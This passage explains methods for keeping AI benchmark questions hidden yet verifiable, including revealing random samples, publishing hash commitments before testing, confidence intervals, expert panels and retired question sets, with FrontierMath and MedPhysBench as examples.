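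An evaluator could show the developer a random quarter of the failures, which in the example is 10 of the 40 questions. After the developer changes the model, the evaluator runs all 40 again. If the model now handles all 10 revealed questions but only 12 of the other 30, the developer has probably trained it on the examples without fixing the underlying fault. If it handles 28 of the 30, the fix seems to work beyond the revealed questions. If the developer can show that four of the 10 were bad questions, the evaluator should recheck the other 30 before publishing anything.

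Some questions are too dangerous to share even in part. The evaluator can instead write new ones that expose the same weakness with harmless details, or describe the pattern in general terms, as the US nuclear agency did for Anthropic. The developer then has to trust the evaluator that the model fails the substitutes for the same reason it fails the originals.

### What evaluators publish

The AAIMES Network, the international network of AI institutes, gives its fullest advice on this in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, hosted by the Canadian government. The paper recommends openness by default. Evaluators should explain the test's purpose, how they ran and scored it, the model's exact version and settings, how uncertain the result is, and any ties to the developer. They should withhold dangerous material, attack methods that would help criminals, and questions that developers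 might train on.

The post divides readers into three groups: the public, who get enough to understand the result; governments and other trusted bodies, who can see more under suitable controls; and developers, who may need detailed findings, including weaknesses, to make their models safer. When an evaluator can't release any of a dataset, the post suggests describing how it wrote and checked the questions, perhaps with some invented examples.

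AAIMES Network also wants evaluators to publish confidence intervals, which show how much a score might change with a different set of similar questions. For a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right, the 95% interval is 74% to 89%. But the interval accounts only for chance in which questions were chosen. If a third of the answer key is wrong, the calculation still gives an interval, but around a misleading score, so readers also need to know how the evaluator checked the key.

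Before it gets access to a model, the UK institute writes down its methods, its scoring and the form it expects the results to take. Its research directors and outside advisers review these plans. Doing this in advance makes it harder to change the rules after seeing the scores. It also lets somebody check the questions before a release date is close and time is short. But the institute chooses the reviewers, and the public can't see what they approved.

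### Fingerprint first, publish later

An evaluator can let outsiders check a hidden test afterwards by publishing a hash of it beforehand. The hash works as a fingerprint of the file, as it does for the software in an enclave. The method has six steps:

1. The evaluator puts the questions, answer key and grading program into one file, and adds a long random string.
2. It calculates the file's hash and publishes it in several places that it doesn't control, so that it can't change the hash or the date later.
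3. The developer commits to a version of its model, ideally by publishing a hash of the weights.
4. The evaluator runs the test. It publishes the score and a hash of a second file, which holds the model's answers and another random string.
5. When it no longer needs the questions, the evaluator publishes both files.
6. Anyone can hash the files, compare the results with the published hashes, and grade the answers again.

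Cryptographers call a hash used this way a commitment. According to *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), a commitment must be hiding, so that nobody can learn the contents from it, and binding, so that nobody can later pass off a different file as the original. *Verifiable Exponential Mechanism for Median Estimation* (2025) bases the binding property on the difficulty of finding two inputs with the same hash. The random string helps with hiding, as it does in a log of hashed requests.

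If the hashes match, the evaluator wrote the questions and answer key before the test and hasn't changed them since. It can't have dropped the questions that a favoured model failed, or altered the answer key to raise a rival's score. Regrading the answers also shows whether the evaluator added up the score correctly.

The match doesn't prove that the questions were good, that the developer never saw them, or that the answers came from the named model. Outsiders can judge the quality of the questions only when they read them, perhaps a year after the score influenced a decision. A dishonest evaluator could also prepare ten tests, publish ten hashes, and later reveal only the test whose result it liked. To prevent this, evaluators should say in advance which hash belongs to which test, and explain why if they never reveal one.

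In the workflow that *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* illustrates, the company receives the audit data before it commits to a model, so it could build a model to suit the audit and commit to that one. *LLM Olympiad* avoids this by freezing every entry before revealing any tasks. It publishes the rules, budgets and syllabus in advance, keeps even the types of problem secret until scoring starts, and releases the tasks and testing software afterwards.

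*Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes recording commitments on a blockchain, a public ledger kept by many computers, so that nobody can quietly backdate one. In its pilot, AI judges changed some of their scores when they no longer judged blind, which is a reason to lock in the scores before revealing anything to the judge. Publishing the hash in a few independent archives would be simpler and give most of the same protection against backdating.

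*MedPhysBench* (2026), a test of medical physics calculations, already uses part of this method. It has published hashes that commit it to the details and wording of its 1,200 hidden questions and to its grading program. Software generates the hidden questions from a secret key, so if they leak, the organisers can generate a fresh set with a new key. Anyone can run a separate set of development questions, which gives outsiders a chance to notice a badly worded template or a faulty grading rule. Generating questions this way suits calculations, because the numbers can change while the method stays the same. It would be much harder to generate good questions about planning a cyberattack.

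An evaluator that must keep most of its test secret could hash each question separately, with its own random string, and reveal only a sample. After a 400-question test, a public lottery could pick the 40 questions to reveal, so that the evaluator can't choose its best ones. If 20 of the 400 questions are faulty, there is about an 88% chance that the sample includes at least one of them. If the test had the same error rate as FrontierMath, readers would find about 17 faulty questions in the sample and know not to trust the score.

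### Panels, split sets and retired questions

Evaluators can't publish questions about weapons, even years later. They could show them to a panel of vetted outsiders, who could use the published hash to confirm that they had received the real test. ARC Prize already has an academic panel that oversees how it handles its hidden tasks.

Epoch AI has an editorial board of mathematicians for another project, a set of unsolved problems. According to its *About FrontierMath*, the board reviewed the submitted problems for mathematical importance. Board members also comment publicly, and Epoch AI published Thomas Bloom's modest verdict that the problems are all at least reasonably difficult and interesting to some mathematicians. A panel for a hidden test could publish an error rate in the same way. But expert review missed many of FrontierMath's errors, so the panel would need enough time to answer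 the questions itself, and each additional member could leak them.

Evaluators can also publish part of the test and hide the rest. AAIMES Network recommends this mainly as a way to detect contamination, using the hidden part as a control. It considers the right proportion an open question, but thinks evaluators have to hide most of the questions because developers can use the published ones to generate similar training data.

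Publishing part of a test helps outsiders estimate how many errors the test contains only if the evaluator picks that part at random. If Epoch AI had picked 12 of its original problems at random, about five would have had errors, and mathematicians who tried them might have reported the errors. Evaluators naturally publish examples they have polished, so readers can learn little from them about the rest of the test.

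Releasing a whole set of questions once a new set replaces it lets outsiders eventually check them all. It also helps them judge the current test. If they find faults in 5% of last year's questions, they can expect a similar share in this year's, provided the same people wrote and checked both sets. But the evaluator needs the right to release the old questions, and Epoch AI lacks that right for the problems OpenAI commissioned.

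For some subjects, an evaluator can do without a secret answer key. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that nobody had solved as of August 2026. Epoch AI publishes them in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, and a model has to prove or disprove each statement within a fixed budget. There is no answer key to leak or get wrong, although the translation of a problem into Lean could still contain a mistake. Once a solution becomes public, later models can learn it, so Epoch AI will eventually need new problems.
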